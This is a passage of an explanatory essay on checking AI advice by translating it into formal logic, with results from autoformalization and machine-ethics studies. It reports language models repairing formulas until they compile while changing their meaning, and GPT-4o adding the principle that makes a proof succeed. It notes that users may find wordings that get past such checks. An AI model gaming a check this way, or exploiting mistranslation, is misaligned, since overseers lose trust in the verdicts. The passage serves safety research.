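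| Supply unstated facts | It adds a water pistol instead of a loaded one | Firing a water pistol is a game, which is permissible |
| State the claim | It writes "some recommended action" instead of "every recommended action" | Waiting is permissible, so the claim is true |
| Run the prover | It runs the prover on contradictory premises, which place the neighbour at his drums and on the stairs at the same time | Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the shooting is permissible |

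The system could catch the last mistake by checking the premises for contradictions. The other four are harder to catch because the formulas are consistent and well formed, and a prover treats Injection and Shooting only as symbols. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a formula about a cube to the left of a tetrahedron. If we rename its symbols P1, P2 and R, the formula is logically the same, but nobody can tell what it is about. Whether a formula is a correct translation therefore depends on a separate list that links each symbol to its meaning.

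### Choosing the concepts

Brunello and colleagues divide autoformalization into choosing the concepts and writing the formula with them. For "Every student passed some exam", a translator could use a relation between students and exams, a single property "passed some exam", or a version that includes grades. All three are correct, but the second can't represent which exam a student passed.

This choice matters for safety. Suppose an answer recommends taking twenty painkillers at once, and the translator writes TakesPainkillers(user). The formula is true, but it leaves out the number, so no rule about overdoses can apply to it.

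If engineers have a hand-built ontology such as SUMO, the translator only has to do the second task. Brunello and colleagues conclude that the best language models do this well with simple prompting. They found no work that directly evaluates how well a program chooses the concepts. This gap is serious for chatbots because users will ask about things that no ontology covers yet.

### How often the meaning survives

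Producing formulas that a computer can read is largely solved. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports a system whose formulas are syntactically correct up to 99 per cent of the time. But a formula can be syntactically correct and still have the wrong quantifier or predicate, and *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that standard parsers and provers can't detect such errors automatically.

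The sentences "there is a dose that is safe for every patient" and "for every patient, there is a safe dose" differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". The second can be true when the first is false, so a robot that confuses them may give everyone the same dose. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a similar swap in a theorem about the largest value of a function. The swapped version means only that for every value there is one at least as large, which is always true because each value is as large as itself. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19 per cent of the translations changed the meaning in some way.

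Researchers often test translations indirectly, by checking whether a prover derives the right conclusions from them. Brunello and colleagues point out that wrong formulas can lead to right conclusions. If a program translated "shot" as a stabbing, the system would still withhold the answer about the neighbour, but for the wrong reason.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured more directly whether translations keep the original meaning. They had several systems translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. A translation "compiles" if Lean accepts it as well formed. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, then graded each compiling translation from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the original. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if both grades were at least 9. For the two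 newest translators, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| Translator | Compiles | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.2 with tools produced translations that compiled 29.5 percentage points more often than they were judged faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were judged unfaithful, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

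Lean's error messages helped create the gap between the number of translations that compiled and the number that were accepted. When GPT-5.2 had no other tools, adding these messages increased the number that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127, so the number that compiled without being accepted rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps repairing a formula until it compiles may end up with one that means something different from the original text.

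One theorem states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Its translation into Lean looks almost identical but is false, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing the identity matrix. Definitions in a moral ontology can cause similar errors. In SUMO, for instance, killing includes killing a weed.

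The results for the two newest models are much better than the table suggests. When Claude Opus 5.5 and a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed the 54 rejected translations, they classified only 4 as wrong and traced most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. These results call for caution because the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. Claude Opus 5.5 was also partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Even so, the large gap for GPT-5.2 is no longer a good guide to how well the best translators handle mathematics.

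A judge's rejections also become less likely to be correct as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of good translations and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are bad, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct, but if only 1 per cent are bad, 8 per cent of its rejections are correct. People who review the rejections would then find mostly false alarms, and may stop taking the judge seriously.

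Results on other texts vary widely. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), models from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families matched the reference translation in 66 to 74 per cent of cases on three standard tests, but in only 23 per cent on a harder one. Brunello and colleagues report that a recent relabelling of FOLIO and MALLS, two widely used collections of sentences and formulas, revealed many ambiguous or incorrect reference formulas, enough to substantially distort models' scores.

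None of these measurements covers moral advice, which is probably harder to translate than mathematics. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, stress that even mathematical statements get their meaning from the surrounding text and unstated conventions. Context matters even more for "one shot will keep him quiet", which would be good advice if the conversation were about a patient in pain.

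### The same moral argument in four logics

A translator also needs a target logic. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested how much the choice of logic matters. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, 47 of them about medical ethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows, all in English.

In one case, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Two of the premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal isn't an autonomous decision because the patient isn't mentally competent.

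The system handles each case as follows:

1. A language model translates the case into the chosen logic.
2. Isabelle, the proof checker that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used, checks the syntax and whether the premises contradict each other.
3. Isabelle's provers try to derive the conclusion.
4. If they fail, the language model uses the failed step to rewrite the explanation, and the system tries again, up to three times.

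With GPT-4o, an older language model, the system ended up with a proof in the following share of cases:

| Logic | All cases (103) | Common sense (10) | Medical ethics (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 80.0% | 12.8% |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 50.0% | 76.6% |
| Conditional obligations with ranked worlds | 51.5% | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| Conditional obligations with factual detachment | 74.8% | 50.0% | 83.0% |

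With a second model, DeepSeek-V1, first-order logic was again the best for common sense and by far the worst for medical ethics. Farjami and colleagues attribute this to the rules that deontic logics already contain. For example, standard deontic logic implies that whatever is obligatory is permissible, while in first-order logic someone has to add this as a premise.

Part of the advantage may come from simpler formulas. The version of standard deontic logic used here turns a whole phrase, such as "the benefit is a reason to treat", into a single symbol. The first-order version describes events and who takes part in them, so more details have to match before a proof succeeds, and the prover has more to check.

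The study tests general inference, with ethics as one of its subjects. It doesn't test whether the system recognises harmful actions or whether its formulas preserve the meaning of the English text. A case counts as a success if the conclusion follows from the premises and the explanation, even if the language model rewrote the explanation to make that happen. For the feverish patient, only the logic with factual detachment led to a proof. GPT-4o had added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. This principle is sensible, but it is also the moral judgement the argument was supposed to justify.

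The same loop might well prove that you ought *not* to give the treatment if it started from that conclusion and added a different principle. Farjami and colleagues don't report trying this, and they make no claim about how the cases should be judged. This would be an important test for a safety system, because a method that can justify either verdict offers no protection.

### Separating moral reasoning from the choice of action

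Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design that keeps the moral rules outside the AI agent. GRACE has three modules:

- **The Moral Module** uses default rules with priorities to derive which types of action are permissible, such as "protect the patient's data".
- **The Decision-Making Module**, which can be almost any AI agent, picks a specific action of a permissible type.
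- **The Guard** checks this action and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type.

The Moral Advisor, a person or committee, can object to what the agent did and give a reason. The Moral Module then adds a rule.

For example, an imaginary therapy assistant has two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The Moral Module classifies the patient's location as private data and derives that the assistant must protect it. The assistant can't send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the foreseeable harm. The Moral Module adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rule about private data.

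Next, the patient sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, while the rule about wishes forbids one. Neither outranks the other, because the advisor's correction ranked the new rule only above rules that applied in the first case. Reporting and not reporting are therefore both permissible, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose. This is a weak point of the design, because that module was supposed to leave moral decisions to the others, and its choice now determines whether anyone tries to save the patient.

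GRACE depends on two translations. The Moral Module has to turn messages into facts such as "harm is foreseeable". If it derived that fact from "my boss will kill me if I'm late", the assistant might call the police. The Guard has to decide whether a specific action belongs to a general type. In the example, it can reject a call meant to report the danger if the number isn't an emergency number. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that this check may only be probabilistic.

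The therapy example concerns harm directly, but it is an illustration of the design, not a test. Jahn and colleagues mention two early prototypes and plan to measure how reliable the agent is and how much the moral rules reduce its performance. The design is attractive because it makes the moral rules easy to find and correct. When the assistant failed to send help, the advisor could correct the failure by adding a single rule instead of retraining a language model.

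### Checking a model's proposals against an ontology

OntoAct, the agent for repairing simulated factories that Lee and colleagues presented in October 2026, has been through more tests. Before OntoAct starts work, a language model reads old maintenance logs and proposes facts and general rules, citing the records that support them. A program accepts a rule only if it has the right form, cites existing records and passes further tests for rules of its kind. During the repair, the program checks the language model's explanations and actions against these rules, treating missing readings as unknown.

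The clearest evidence for such checks comes from the survival game. Lee and colleagues compared OntoAct with its rival IfR only on resource conditions that both had learned correctly. In OntoAct, the language model proposed 245 commands, 70 of which violated one of these conditions. The program sent all 70 back, and none of the 136 commands that OntoAct carried out violated a condition. IfR, which gives the language model its rules in ordinary English, violated them in 20 of 107 commands. This suggests that, once a rule has been learned correctly, a separate program enforces it much more reliably than a language model that has only read it.

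In a simulated household, OntoAct completed 132 of 134 tasks, compared with 129 for WALL-E, and called the language model about half as often. All these tests measure task success, so a repair that fixed a factory but injured a worker would count as a success if the simulation included workers. Lee and colleagues say that the program is a step towards making agents easier to audit, "not a safety guarantee".

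### A proof that depends on an unverified translator

The main argument for combining language models with provers is that each supplies what the other lacks. A language model has broad knowledge, so it could add the missing rule that petrol engines are combustion engines without anyone having to write it. A prover applies rules consistently and produces a verdict that people can inspect. If the system approves the advice about the neighbour, an engineer can look through the proof and find the premise that the shot is an injection.

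Critics can reply that the guarantee now depends on translation, the least reliable part of the system. In the proof about the generator in the garage, a program has to translate five facts from English. If it gets each fact right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 90 per cent of the time. The prover makes only the inference certain, which was probably the easiest part to get right. Users may also find wordings that the program mistranslates and use them to get dangerous answers.

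This objection is correct about the guarantee, but the combination may still be useful. A language model that judges harm directly can misread the same words, and it leaves no premises to inspect. The combination's practical value depends on whether people can reduce translation errors enough, and there are several proposals for doing so.

One way to reduce translation errors is to translate the sentence into a formula several times and take a vote. If three translators are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always go wrong on the same sentences, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. The actual error rate is probably between these two figures, since Zhang and colleagues warn that different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

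A majority vote may also be the wrong method for a safety check. If two translators read "shot" as an injection and one reads it as gunfire, the system releases the answer. It seems better to run the prover on all three translations and, if any fails, withhold the answer or ask the user what they mean. This will block more harmless answers, but disagreement between translators is a good sign that the sentence is ambiguous.

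Another proposal is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original text. *LOGICPO* (2025) does this with a numerical measure of text similarity. Such a measure may miss a single "not", which matters a great deal in a moral rule. Brunello and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which a solver checks whether a formula and its back-translation are logically equivalent.

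Translating back can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose the translator writes GivesShot(user, neighbour), and the ontology defines GivesShot as giving an injection. The formula translates back as "the user gives the neighbour a shot", which looks right. The mistake becomes visible only if the program uses the definition instead of the name and produces "the user injects the neighbour with medicine".

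A program with fixed rules, rather than another language model, can check the translation. FOL-Proof derives readings of a sentence from its grammar and certifies a formula that agrees with one of them. In five cases, though, it certified a reading that the grammar allows but speakers wouldn't normally intend.

That leaves human review. People know what they meant, and they can sometimes check a translation without reading logic. The program Olson used to read norms displays sets of possible meanings for a sentence such as "you should not eat in the library". If the choices for a word are "injection" and "gunfire", anyone can pick the right one.

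Reviewing whole formulas is much harder. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers gave the matrix translation scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On a set of 69 mostly wrong translations, any two reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The majority also approved two translations in which Lean later confirmed an error, including one that had dropped a necessary condition.

Human review is most useful for text that rarely changes. A hospital can have several people check the translation of a robot's fifty rules, test it on cases with known answers, and then use the same formulas for years. Nobody can do this for a chatbot that writes a million answers a day. Its developers can have people check a random sample to estimate how often the translator is wrong, but this doesn't reveal which of the other answers it mistranslated.
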